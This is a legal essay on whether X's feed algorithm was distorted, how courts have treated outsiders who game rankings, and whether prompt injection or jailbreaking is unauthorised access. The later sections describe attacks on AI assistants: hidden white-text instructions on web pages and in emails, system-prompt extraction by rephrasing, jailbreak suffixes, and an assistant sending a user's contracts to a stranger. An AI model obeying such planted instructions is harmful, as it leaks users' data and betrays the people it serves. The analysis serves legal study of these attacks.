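Researchers have mostly used the chronological feed as the baseline, because they can observe it. Twitter ran the largest experiment itself, years before Musk bought the company. When it introduced machine-learned ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared them with a 4% sample of everyone else. The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds* reports that the groups had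 11.6 million and 46.5 million users.

Huszár and colleagues counted how many people in each group saw posts from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. On their scale, 0% means that ranking did not change a party's reach, and 100% means that ranking doubled it. In six of the seven countries, including France, the main party of the right gained more than the main party of the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Liberals scored 43% and the Conservatives 167%. Germany showed no significant difference. The researchers found no link between party and amplification for individual politicians, and they did not identify what caused the gaps between parties. Twitter's ranking already favoured the right under its previous owners, so for a French court, a tilt to the right on X is weak evidence that Musk ordered one.

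*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports the most thorough recent experiment. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 finished. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of the chronological one. People who moved to the algorithmic feed shifted towards conservative positions on policy and current events by a small but statistically significant 0.12 standard deviations. Moving to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

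The chronological feed is a problematic baseline for what users would see without X's algorithm, because the algorithm had already altered it. Gauthier and colleagues explain that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in those of people who had not. The researchers also point out that X could have modified the algorithm during the study without their knowing.

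Other work suggests that much of the tilt comes from how accounts behave. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) analysed feeds collected from 806 Americans in February 2023, and matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones. Right-leaning accounts gained more from the algorithm, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for posting style, verification and whether Musk had replied to or retweeted the account. The algorithm seems to have rewarded agitating posts and closeness to Musk, and right-leaning accounts had more of both. That would not support a charge that someone at X had set out to boost one party.

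*Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) reports that X's default feed showed more content from the far-right AfD than from any other party. Engagement explained part of this, and unknown factors related to party explained some of the rest. Another study found that in 2020 the algorithm generally amplified far-right parties, including the AfD, less than moderate ones. The results differ, but the two studies measured different things, and Twitter's owner, staff and users changed between them. A party-related difference that engagement doesn't explain can help investigators decide where to look, but a judge could not convict on it.

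### One account in July 2024

Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology and Mark Andrejevic of Monash University came closer to what a prosecutor needs, because they looked for the date when engagement changed. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) tracked Musk's account and other prominent political accounts from January to October 2024. A statistical test found a sudden break around 13 July, the day Musk endorsed Donald Trump. Views of Musk's posts then rose by 138%, retweets by 238% and likes by 186%, compared with 57%, 152% and 130% for the other accounts.

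In a second comparison, of five Republican-leaning and five Democratic-leaning accounts, the Republican accounts gained about 950,000 extra views but no significant advantage in retweets (Iyer, 2024, *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*). Pixel Envy's blog post *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* raises the serious objection that the paper never mentions that a gunman tried to kill Trump on the same day. In addition, the Democrats in the sample were politicians, while the Republicans were commentators and Trump's son.

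This example uses invented numbers to show how much an outside auditor could learn. Suppose a feed shows only posts that score at least 0.3. The earlier post, with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, scored exactly 0.3, so this user sees it. For a user half as interested, it scores 0.15 and is not shown. Suppose also that one account reaches a million viewers a day and 12% of them like what they see, which gives it 120,000 likes a day.

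An engineer now secretly doubles every score for that account. The half-interested users' scores reach 0.3, so another million people start seeing its posts. Of these, 7% click like, so total likes rise to 190,000 and the like rate falls to 9.5%. Suppose instead that nobody changes the algorithm, but a news event makes everyone twice as likely to like the account's posts and reply to them. The same two million people see the posts, and 380,000 of them click like, a rate of 19%. Views double in both cases, but the auditor can tell them apart because the like rate falls in the first and rises in the second.

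The method fails when interest rises and the engineer boosts the scores at the same time. If interest rises by a quarter and the engineer multiplies the scores by 1.6, views double again and the like rate is 11.9%, almost what it was before. The auditor could check similar accounts to see whether more people were simply using the site. She could not easily rule out a news event that brought in curious people who look without liking, because only the platform has its model's predictions for each viewer. With inside access, she could run the same stored posts through the old and new settings, and the factor of 1.6 would appear for one account and no other.

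The same test gives a rough result on the real figures, because real feeds have no fixed cut-off. Musk's likes per view rose by about 20% after 13 July, while those of the comparison accounts rose by about 46%. A boost alone should have lowered his rate. The figures fit a surge of interest, perhaps combined with a boost, but Graham and Andrejevic wrote that without access to X it was "impossible to know for sure".

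### Evidence of who did it and why

In February 2023 better evidence came from inside the company. The news site Platformer reported that about 80 engineers had worked on the algorithm after a Super Bowl post by President Joe Biden outperformed Musk's. They reportedly multiplied the reach of Musk's posts by 1,000, according to ADM+S's *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach*. The feeds that Efstratiou and colleagues analysed come from the same weeks. Musk appeared in the algorithmic feeds of 179 of their 376 matched participants and in the chronological feeds of 94. The insiders described the order and the motive, and the feeds independently showed an effect. Prosecutors would want both kinds of evidence for the period they are investigating.

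A court could start with the code's history, since software companies normally record every change with its author, date and stated reason. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, describes how Twitter deleted code that counted how often the site served posts from particular groups of users, soon after publishing that code in 2023. The deletion and its description remained in the public record.

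Engineers can also change a feed without touching the code. The ranking code that X published in September 2025 contains 30 weights, and Bekavac and Mayer found that all of them default to zero. X sets the real values separately while the system is running, and can set different values for different groups of users. Investigators would therefore need the log of those settings, including who changed each one. They should also ask about the code's label for posts as left, right or neutral. According to the programmers' comment, the label does not affect recommendations. But if X switched on the associated logging, it has a record of how many posts of each kind it served to each user, which would be far better evidence than any outside sample.

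Distortion is harder to find in a learned model. If X retrains its ranking model on different data and the new version shows more posts from one party, the code and settings may not mention that party at all. Investigators would have to find out who chose the data, what tests they ran and whether anyone noticed the result. Article 323-2 requires an intentional act, so internal messages matter most here. For example, a message from an engineer saying that the boost must be live before the election and must stay out of the release notes would show both intent and concealment. Witnesses can explain undocumented changes, if investigators can reach them.

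### What X has published, and what it has refused

X has disclosed more of its ranking system than other large social networks have. It released code in March 2023 and updated it that July and again in September 2025. In January 2026 it opened a new repository for a rewritten system, and Musk promised releases every four weeks with notes on the changes, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). That version lacked the weights, as heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted, but the release of 13 August 2026 included them. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it, and that X also published its visibility filters.

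These releases are less useful for judging the past. X made no substantive update to its public code between July 2023 and September 2025, a gap that covers Musk's endorsement of Trump, the American election and Bothorel's complaint. Bekavac and Mayer traced the September 2025 code backwards from the finished feed and found 13 points where the running system depended on something X had left out, such as the ranking models or Grok's instructions for labelling spam. Outsiders also cannot check that the published code is the code that runs. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July 2026 to publish X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that it matches the running code. *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) notes that X's earlier offers of transparency fell short. If X does keep publishing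 its code, a secret boost would contradict a specific, dated public document.

French investigators asked for the algorithm a year before that promise, in a judicial request sent to X on 19 July 2025. X said the request included real-time data on all users' posts. Prosecutors said they wanted only the algorithm and had offered a secure channel for it, according to *X says it won't cooperate with 'politically motivated' French probe*, a Reuters report in ThePrint. X replied that it had a legal right to refuse.

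X also said that two researchers, David Chavalarias and Maziyar Panahi, would examine the material, and accused both of "open hostility". According to *Researcher threatens X with lawsuit after falsely linking him to French probe* (Belanger, 2025), X said Chavalarias leads Escape X, a campaign encouraging people to leave the platform. Panahi denied any part in the investigation and said X had named him by mistake because of past projects with Chavalarias.

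The objection to Chavalarias is reasonable if X described his role correctly. Someone who campaigns against a company should not advise a court on whether its software has been distorted, especially when the answer depends on the choice of baseline. But the remedy is to use a different expert, and X withheld the algorithm from all experts. The August 2026 release does not make up for that refusal, because X has not published the models, settings and stored posts from 2024 and early 2025. An expert would need those to run the auditor's test on the period Bothorel complained about.

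## Is it a crime for outsiders to game a ranking algorithm?

Courts can much more easily establish how a feed should have worked when outsiders distort it. If a platform ranks comments by likes, for example, it can testify that it meant to count the readers who liked them. South Korean courts have imprisoned people for feeding a website false votes. Elsewhere, prosecutors have usually needed another wrong as well, such as hijacking a router, cheating an advertiser or bribing a voter.

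### Valid accounts, false counts

Suppose a news site ranks comments by number of likes. The top comment has 900 likes, and a campaigner wants to replace it with one that has 40. He runs a program that logs in to 1,000 accounts, all opened in the normal way, and likes the comment once from each. It now has 1,040 likes and appears first for every reader.

The campaigner entered only areas that the site opens to every member, so he passes the gates test. The site's software also worked correctly, counting 1,000 clicks as 1,000. But the site meant the total to show how many readers liked the comment, and it no longer does. Interference offences, such as section 3 of the British Act or France's article 323-3, fit this conduct better than access offences because they depend on what a person does to a system or its data.

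He could answer that the site's owner invites members to click. A teenager who had flooded his former employer with emails made a similar argument in an English court in 2006, saying that a mail server exists to receive emails. The judges held that the owner's implied consent did not cover messages sent to disrupt the system. By the same reasoning, the owner of a site that invites readers to vote has not consented to 1,000 votes from one person.

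Outsiders who game a ranking through other people's accounts may still commit an access offence. South Korea's network law forbids entering a network without permission or beyond the permission given. In June 2021, the Supreme Court of Korea (2021) held that an intruder can break this rule without defeating any security measure, for example by improperly using someone else's ID and password.

### Druking and the comments on Naver

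Naver is South Korea's biggest web portal, and many Koreans read the news there. Readers can like or dislike each other's comments, and the votes help decide which comments appear first. From late 2016, the blogger Kim Dong-won, known as Druking, manipulated those votes with King Crab, a macro program that repeated inputs automatically. *Ruling camp should apologize*, an editorial on Daum, reports that the manipulation in 2017 involved more than 1.1 million comments and 88.4 million signals, or about 75 signals per comment. In February 2020 the Supreme Court confirmed a three-year prison sentence for offences including the comment manipulation and bribery, according to *'Comment Manipulation' by Druking Kim Dong-won Sentenced to 3 Years*.

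Prosecutors used article 314(2) of Korea's Criminal Act, which extends the offence of obstructing business to computers. It applies to anyone who damages a computer or its records, enters false information or an improper command, or uses some other means to disrupt data processing, and thereby obstructs someone's business. *The Criminal Offense of ‘Obstruction of Business’ in Korea* (2026) describes the protected interest as the "freedom of business" and gives the maximum penalty as five years in prison or a fine of 15 million won. Many countries leave obstruction of business to the civil courts.

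The Supreme Court of Korea (2021) explained these elements in an April ruling about fake viewers and fake searches. The disruption must actually happen, so the computer must fail to do what it is for or do something else. A risk of obstructing business is enough, however. A person who sends false clicks to a portal therefore commits the offence once the portal's statistics include them, even if no search result moves up or down. Korean prosecutors avoid most of the measurement problems in the X case because they must show that false data entered the count, but not what the ranking would otherwise have been.

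The same ruling also limits the offence. The defendants had used one program to inflate the audience of an internet broadcaster, and the Court upheld their convictions for that. They had also sold a program for pushing posts up Naver's search results. The Court upheld their acquittal on that charge because investigators had not established when or where any buyer ran the program, or what false data it sent. The defendants were also charged with distributing malware. That charge failed because both programs repeated ordinary actions at roughly a human user's speed, and nobody showed that they had hindered a server. A program can therefore disrupt "data processing" in the sense of article 314(2) by making the numbers misleading, even if it does not harm the machine that receives its clicks.

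The most prominent defendant in the Druking affair was Kim Kyoung-soo, governor of South Gyeongsang province and an ally of President Moon Jae-in. *Governor Kim Kyoung-soo sentenced to 2 years for online opinion-rigging* (Lee, 2019) describes how a Seoul court convicted him of conspiring with Druking and jailed him immediately. Asia Economy reported that much of the case depended on whether he had watched a demonstration of King Crab at Druking's office. On 21 July 2021 the Supreme Court of Korea (2021) upheld his conviction and two-year sentence. It accepted the appeal court's finding that he had meant to take part and had contributed enough to share control of the crime, which made him a co-principal even though others ran the software.

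Prosecutors had also accused the governor of breaking election law by offering to get a lawyer favoured by Druking appointed consul general in Sendai, Japan, in return for help in the June 2018 local elections. The appeal court acquitted him, partly because no candidate had yet come forward when he made the offer. The Supreme Court called that reason a legal error but left the acquittal in place because the evidence did not link the offer to those elections. The governor therefore went to prison for obstructing business, although the public scandal was about influencing voters.

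### Clicks that cost money

Advertisers on Naver's "Powerlink" pay for each click. In July 2017, the head of a document appraisal company searched for certain keywords and clicked on a competitor's advertisement about 380 times, using up the competitor's money until the advertisement disappeared. Kim reports in *A Man in His 60s Fined 3 Million Won* that the Supreme Court upheld a fine of that amount on charges that included obstruction of business. The clicks came from a real person but falsely implied interest in the product. Korean lawyers have debated whether such a click counts as an "illegitimate order" to the computer, a question discussed in *인터넷 검색광고의 부정클릭과 부정한 명령입력*, an article on click fraud in search advertising.

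American prosecutors have relied mainly on wire fraud, an offence from the 1950s that covers schemes to obtain money or property by lies sent over a wire. Aleksandr Zhukov rented servers in data centres and programmed them to imitate people looking at web pages with advertisements, and advertisers paid for these fake views. In 2021 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Zhukov of wire fraud and money laundering, and the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

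Another Brooklyn case, against Fabio Gasperini, involved the CFAA because he had taken over other people's servers and used them to generate clicks. In 2017 the jury acquitted him of wire fraud and convicted him on a single misdemeanour count of unauthorised access, which concerned the servers he had broken into and not the advertising companies he was accused of cheating.

Wire fraud would not have worked against Druking, because his false votes were not meant to get anybody's money. An American prosecutor would have had to use the CFAA's damage offence and argue that 88 million fake signals impaired the integrity of Naver's data. The definition of damage is broad enough to allow this argument, but the defence would reply that the database recorded every click accurately.

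### Hijacked routers in China

Traffic hijacking means secretly sending internet users somewhere other than the page they asked for, usually because a website pays for visitors. In China, it can be charged as damaging a computer information system under article 286 of the Criminal Law, or as illegally controlling one under article 285. In serious cases, damage carries up to five years in prison and control up to three.

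In *我国数据犯罪的司法困境与出路*, 杨 identifies a 2015 judgment of the Pudong court in Shanghai as China's first traffic-hijacking case. The two defendants used malicious code to change router settings, so that users who typed the address of one web directory were sent to a rival one. The court found them guilty of damaging computer systems and gave them suspended sentences of three years. The Supreme People's Court later made the judgment Guiding Case 102, which lower courts must take into account in similar cases.

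Guiding Case 145 concerns search rankings more directly. The defendants planted backdoors in poorly protected web servers and uploaded pages full of gambling keywords, to make search engines more likely to show gambling advertisements. The offence was illegal control of the servers rather than damage to them, because the defendants had added and altered data without substantially impairing how the servers worked. The search engines whose results they were trying to manipulate were not the victims of the offence.

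Lawyers have tried to turn these results into a rule. 刘 and 陈 argue in *流量劫持的刑法定性* that corrupting the servers that translate website names into addresses is damage, partly because a judicial interpretation specifically protects those servers. They consider planting code on visitors' machines closer to illegal control, since the attacker can then make the machines do various things. 陈 and 戴 (2023) report that police in Shengzhou, in Zhejiang province, treated a subtler scheme as illegal control. Office browsers there opened the right portals, but with a longer address that credited the visit to a gang's paid links. Users lost nothing, and police noticed the scheme during a routine check.

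于 and 宋 (2023) argue in *破坏计算机信息系统罪罪量要素的界定* that courts have made the damage offence a catch-all, and that they should convict only when someone has seriously harmed the normal operation of a system. They also argue that courts should not measure seriousness by the offender's illegal earnings, which show how profitable a scheme was, not how badly it affected a computer. The criticism would also apply to prosecuting fake clicks under article 286, because a site that receives them usually keeps running normally.

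### Romania's missing computer charge

Călin Georgescu, a little-known ultranationalist, won the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024, and the Constitutional Court then annulled it. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) traced spikes of activity on Telegram and TikTok before the vote and counted 1.4 billion views of Georgescu's TikTok content. According to VSquare's summary, Romanian intelligence described support from a network of fake accounts, real users who coordinated on Telegram and Discord, and paid influencers.

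Some of these tactics are much more deceptive than others. A like from a fake account is false in the same way as Druking's likes were. When a real user likes a video because a Telegram group asked him to, the platform has counted one real person, and a law that punished him would also cover fan clubs and trade unions. A paid influencer's video is what it appears to be, apart from the hidden payment.

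TikTok's figures do not show how much the fake accounts contributed. InfoRadar (2025), a Romanian defence ministry site, reports that the company prevented 4.4 million fake likes and 1.6 million fake follow requests in Romania between 5 and 14 December. Georgescu had already won the first round by then, and most of TikTok's removals also came after it.

In December 2024 prosecutors searched the home of Bogdan Peșchir, a businessman who had spent heavily on TikTok under the name "bogpr". They were investigating voter bribery, money laundering, the promotion of fascist organisations and *fals informatic*, which is computer forgery under article 7 of the Budapest Convention, although Radio Moldova's *Romanian politician accused of illicit TikTok campaign* translates it as "computer fraud". An account impersonating a candidate might count as false data with legal consequences, but a like almost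 certainly would not.

Prosecutors sent Peșchir for trial on 9 October 2026, charging him only with voter corruption. They allege 874 acts between 13 October and 27 November 2024, according to Dediu's *Bogdan Peșchir a fost trimis în judecată pentru coruperea alegătorilor* (2026). Of these, 868 were TikTok gifts worth about $251,000 to 105 users, and six were cryptocurrency transfers worth about $39,000 to two people. He remains free, and the case is before a court in Braşov, according to BlackSeaNews' *В Румынии судят спонсора пророссийского кандидата Джорджеску за подкуп избирателей*.

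In transcripts from the case file, published by Mediafax in *„Le-am dat șah-mat la TikTok. Punem președinte nou* (2026), Peșchir offers money and methods to take the candidate's livestreams to the top of TikTok's rankings. That is gaming an algorithm, but TikTok sells gifts, and a user who buys 868 of them has given the system true information about what he paid. The computer charge would therefore have been hard to prove on these facts, even if prosecutors could show that the gifts affected the rankings.

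### Who was the victim?

The offences used in these cases protect quite different interests.

| Conduct | Offence | Protected interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False votes on Naver comments | Obstructing business by computer | The portal's business | Three years for Druking, two for the governor |
| Altered routers (Guiding Case 102) | Damage to a computer system | The system's normal operation | Three years, suspended |
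| Search spam on hacked servers (Guiding Case 145) | Illegal control of a computer system | The owners' control of their servers | Convictions |
| Simulated views of advertisements (Zhukov) | Wire fraud | The advertisers' money | Ten years |
| TikTok gifts to influencers (Peșchir) | Voter corruption | The voters' free choice | Awaiting trial |

Who can be guilty depends on which interest the law protects. The Korean offence protects a business from others, so it suits a case against outsiders but would be of little use against a platform that changed its own feed, which is what French prosecutors accuse X of doing. It also depends heavily on what the platform wants. If a site quietly welcomed fake engagement because it made the site look busier, the site would be hard to treat as a victim, and the offence would not protect the readers who were misled.

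Some lawyers want to protect the information itself. *流量劫持罪名认定的困境与纾解* (许 2024) considers virtual property, online order and system security as interests the law might protect in traffic hijacking cases, and prefers data security. The Korean access offence already protects the reliability of a network's information, but only against people who enter improperly. A general offence of making public information unreliable would cover Druking's conduct directly. It would also come close to criminalising lies online, which is a good reason to limit it to counts, records and other things a person can check.

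### Text written for AI assistants

Businesses can now try to influence AI assistants in the same way. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for a quiet hotel in Lisbon, and the assistant searches the web, reads several pages and recommends one. One hotel's website claims in visible text to be the quietest in the city. A second hotel claims to have won a noise survey that never took place. A third hides a sentence in white text on a white background, telling any AI system that reads the page to recommend the hotel above all others.

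The first hotel is advertising. Article 314(2) could plausibly cover the other two hotels, because an invented survey is false information and a hidden instruction looks like an improper command. An assistant that recommends a hotel because of a hidden instruction no longer serves its purpose, which satisfies the Korean test of disruption. The article also requires interference with a business, but a risk to the AI company's business of giving useful answers would be enough.

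But Druking's software sent signals to the portal, whereas the hotel only edited its own website, which the assistant then read. The words "other means" may be broad enough to cover the hotel's conduct. An AI company also knows that the open web is full of promotion, so a court could find that it accepted a good deal of exaggeration when it sent its assistant there. Search engines have dealt with keyword-stuffed websites for decades, usually by ranking them lower. Strict construction is a reason to treat the invented survey as a matter for consumer law. The hidden sentence is harder to excuse, because its only purpose is to steer the software.

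The Chinese decisions are less likely to apply. The gambling group in Guiding Case 145 broke into servers, which the hotel has not done. Swaying one recommendation also falls far short of the general control over a machine that 刘 and 陈 have in mind. Because the assistant still works normally, 于 and 宋 would not call it damage.

Even in Korea, the crime would be hard to prove. A portal's statistics show whether they include a false click, but an assistant keeps no such tally, and it may read the hidden sentence and ignore it. Investigators would need the record of what the assistant read before it answered. They could then ask the same model the same question many times, with and without the sentence, and compare how often the hotel came first. A consultancy that sells hidden sentences to hotels would be even harder to convict. Prosecutors would have to show that a customer used the product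 and that a computer processed it, the same requirement that saved the sellers of the Naver program from conviction.

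## Is prompt injection or jailbreaking unauthorised access?

A hotel that hides a sentence telling AI assistants to recommend it takes no information from anyone's computer, so section 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA does not apply. A stranger who plants instructions for an AI assistant in an email and receives somebody's private files probably commits an offence under that section, but a customer who persuades a chatbot to reveal its own system prompt probably does not. Scholars dispute both answers, and the companies in three American lawsuits over the question withdrew or settled before a judge had to decide it.

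### Three ways to mislead a model

Direct prompt injection exploits the way an operator's software assembles the text that a language model reads. OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot for doctors, gives a simple example in its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) against a rival. A shop's software tells the model to report the status of the following order, then pastes in whatever the customer has typed. If, instead of an order number, he types an instruction to drop the task and hand over someone else's account data, the model receives two conflicting instructions in one text and may follow the customer's.

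In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts an instruction in something the model will read for another person, such as a hotel's web page or an email, without ever talking to the model himself. Khanna's *Ignore Prior Instructions* lists attacks that security researchers have documented, including hidden text that directs an assistant to leak passwords, make a $5,000 payment or delete backups.

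A jailbreak is an attempt to get around the restrictions that a developer trained into a model. Users wrap the forbidden request in a story or role-play, or add a string of odd characters that weakens refusals. In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024), law professor Kilovaty describes a model that declined to write a social media post encouraging drunk driving, then wrote one after researchers added a string of letters and symbols. Kilovaty also calls jailbreaks prompt injection, and most of the article's examples are jailbreaks.

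### A customer asks for the instructions

Suppose a bank uses a system prompt to instruct its assistant to discuss only the bank's products and keep its instructions confidential. A customer logs in to her own account, opens the chat and asks for the instructions. The assistant declines, so she tries a dozen other phrasings, some disguised as questions about mortgages, and one works.

The bank's customer intentionally used the bank's server, which is a protected computer. It is harder to decide whether she went anywhere that was off limits to her. Kilovaty argues that she did, because the gates test depends on whether code stops a person from doing something or reaching some data, and every generative AI system has code that separates permitted from forbidden content. On this argument, a user who knowingly gets round that code has no authorisation. In 2024 Kilovaty called this access without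 authorisation, but *Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty, 2025) treats it as exceeding authorised access, because the attacker reaches parts of the AI that the developers did not open to users. The later classification fits the bank's customer better, since she has a valid login.

Kilovaty compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A website's search box inserts whatever a visitor types into a command written in SQL, a database language. A visitor who types the right punctuation followed by his own command can make the database run that command too, which may display a table of private records. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, quoted by Khanna, considers this unauthorised and illegal because it is "contrary to the intended function of the web browser" and breaks the norms about how people may properly get information from a server. Prompt injection looks much the same,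 since in both attacks the software treats something a visitor typed as an instruction.

Kerr's reasons apply less well to the bank's customer, however. Nobody intends a search box to take commands, but a chatbot is meant to take requests in ordinary language, and OpenEvidence itself says in its complaint that such a system must be able to respond to whatever a user types. Programmers can also stop SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, and Khanna quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'".

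### Is a refusal a gate or a habit?

Much of Kilovaty's argument depends on describing the restrictions on AI models as "hard-coded", which is mostly wrong. A developer teaches a model to refuse by training it on examples, which adjusts billions of numbers until refusals become likely. No line of the program forbids anything. The line about confidentiality in the bank's system prompt is an English instruction to the model. Some operators add an ordinary program that scans each answer and blocks any that repeats the system prompt. Kilovaty's argument is stronger against a user who evades that program, because that restriction is written in code.

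Kilovaty reports Kerr's view that bypassing code is a crime only if the code is a "real barrier" and not a "speed bump". Kilovaty concedes that this distinction is difficult to apply to generative AI.

One way to apply it would be to measure how often the barrier holds. If a model declines to reveal its system prompt 99 times out of 100, and each attempt is independent, a customer who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it at least once. But an unreliable barrier can still be a gate. A thief who tries 100 of the 10,000 possible four-digit PINs has a 1% chance of getting in, and if he does, nobody would say that he had permission because the lock was weak.

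A better test is whether the barrier checks who someone is. The bank gives a PIN to one person, and a thief who guesses it is impersonating that person. A model's refusal depends mainly on the wording of the request. The model cannot reliably distinguish the bank's engineer from the bank's customer, and either would get the system prompt with the right phrasing. Refusing is a fairly useful behaviour of the software, but it does not separate people who are allowed in from people who are not.

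The prosecutor could also argue that the bank's terms of use, rather than the assistant's refusals, put the system prompt off limits. The terms could forbid customers to extract it, as OpenEvidence's forbid attempts to circumvent its protections. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court left open whether a written rule can close part of a computer. If it can, the system prompt might be like the games folder that an employer forbids staff to open but does not protect with a password, and the assistant's refusals would be evidence that the customer knew the rule. However, the model receives the system prompt and the customer's questions as one text, so it is hard to call the system prompt a separate area. The rule of lenity also tells judges to resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

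The other elements are easier. The customer obtained information if the text was genuine. Models sometimes make things up, so prosecutors would have to compare her transcript with the real system prompt. Kilovaty accepts that ordinary users may get past a restriction by accident, and would look for intent in the wording and structure of the prompt. A dozen disguised requests after a refusal are good evidence of intent, while one blunt question suggests only that she was curious.

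### Recipes and other people's balances

In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney examine different types of prompt injection separately under the Act. This makes sense, because whether prompt injection is unauthorised access depends on what the user gets out of the model.

A jailbreak produces text that the developer trained the model not to write, such as instructions for making a bomb. Kilovaty argues that the user still obtains information from a protected computer, and that it makes little difference whether the information was already in a database or the model generated it. The user does get information in the everyday sense, but if the model composed the instructions, it is hard to say which part of the computer the user entered to get them. The model used the same weights that it uses to write ordinary text, and the user had permission to generate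 text with it.

Treating jailbreaking as unauthorised access would also produce penalties that don't match the danger of the output. Kilovaty wants prosecutors to concentrate on seriously harmful outputs, such as malicious code and sexual images of children, but the Act grades the offence by the information's value and the offender's purpose, not by how dangerous the information is. A company that extracted a rival's mundane system prompt to improve its own product could commit a felony, while a teenager who got a bomb recipe out of curiosity would commit a misdemeanour. The researchers who obtained the drunk-driving post would apparently commit one too. Kilovaty recognises the problem and suggests that criminalising some of this conduct may require a new approach to authorisation based on the user's state of mind and the nature of the content, which seems like a change for Congress to make.

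The case against the user is much stronger when she gets another person's data. Suppose the bank lets its assistant open every customer's account and relies on the system prompt to limit it to the logged-in customer's account. A customer persuades it to read out her neighbour's balance. The neighbour's account is an area of the computer in the ordinary sense, and the bank's login system keeps her out of it everywhere else. She knows it is off limits, whatever the model does. Her lawyer would say that the bank left this route open, which was careless, but a customer who finds her neighbour's records behind a broken login page is not entitled to read them either.

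### An email that the assistant obeys

Suppose an office manager has an AI assistant that sorts her inbox and can open her firm's files. A stranger sends her an email with white text on a white background below the visible message. He uses this text to instruct any assistant that reads the email to find the contracts folder and send it to him. The assistant does so before she looks at her inbox.

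Khanna, an undergraduate at Cornell when the article appeared, argues that the CFAA does not cover this kind of attack. The stranger never passes a gate, because he only writes a message. The assistant does pass the gates, but it has the manager's permission to open both the email and the folder. The assistant also can't have the intent that the statute requires, because it is software. Khanna says that, on a strict reading of *Van Buren*, the attack succeeds without anyone exceeding their authorised access.

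The gap is probably much narrower than that. Many viruses have always worked this way. A malicious attachment can run with all the permissions of the victim who clicks on it and open files that the victim is entitled to open, but nobody infers that its sender has accessed nothing. Prosecutors can also use 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), a general rule of federal criminal law that Khanna does not discuss. It makes a person guilty as a principal if he wilfully causes an act that would be an offence if he performed it himself. If the stranger had opened the contracts folder directly, he would have been the outside hacker whom the words "without authorization" describe, because he had no right to use the firm's computers for that purpose.

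On this approach the assistant's state of mind is irrelevant. The stranger's is easy to prove, because there is no innocent reason to use hidden text to tell someone's software to send out her contracts.

His lawyer would concentrate on causation, arguing that a virus runs as its author wrote it, whereas a model may ignore an instruction in an email, and usually should. That affects the odds of success, but if one email in fifty works, the sender has still caused that disclosure, just as a fraudster causes the loss when one recipient in fifty believes his letter. It is harder to tell whether judges will accept that "accesses" includes what somebody else's software does after reading a message. The Ninth Circuit ruled on access through an AI assistant in Amazon's case against Perplexity in August 2026, but Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*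 (2026) notes that the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, so the ruling was not final on the merits. Another important difference is that Perplexity's users had asked the assistant to shop for them, whereas the office manager had asked for nothing of the kind.

The stranger obtains information once the contracts reach him. If the firm's mail software blocks the outgoing message, prosecutors can still charge him with an attempt under section 1030(b). If the hidden text only asks for praise, he obtains nothing. Khanna's article, for example, opens with an instruction for any AI that reads it to find the article extremely insightful.

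### OpenEvidence and its rivals

OpenEvidence filed the first of its three lawsuits in February 2025, against Pathway Medical, a Montreal company with a competing chatbot for doctors, and Louis Mullie, its co-founder and chief medical officer. OpenEvidence alleged that Mullie had registered in September 2024 with the identification number of a medical professional in Pensacola, Florida, and had sent its chatbot dozens of prompt injections that November. He also typed "Haha pwned!!", gamers' slang for a humiliating defeat. Several of the prompts combined a question about a drug with a request for the system prompt. Another asked what he should prescribe to his own AI so that it would answer like OpenEvidence's.

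OpenEvidence compared ordinary testing of a competitor's chatbot to buying a rival's soda and tasting it, and prompt injection to sneaking onto the rival's premises for the recipe. It alleged "on information and belief" that Pathway had obtained some or all of the system prompt, but it did not quote any answer in which its chatbot revealed anything confidential.

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) described the episode as one fifteen-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope. According to Pathway, Mullie used his real name and email address, and as a Canadian doctor he had no American identification number to enter. Pathway also accused OpenEvidence's technical lead of posing as a doctor to open an account on Pathway's platform.

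Pathway responded to the CFAA claim by arguing that the Act does not cover a website open to the public, that Pathway had obtained nothing, and that OpenEvidence had suffered no technological harm, only the expense of blocking a competitor's accounts.

Pathway's strongest defence on the facts alleged was that it had obtained nothing. Section 1030(a)(2) requires a person to obtain information, and OpenEvidence wanted the court to infer a successful theft from failed attempts. But a court that reads "information" literally might count the chatbot's refusals as information.

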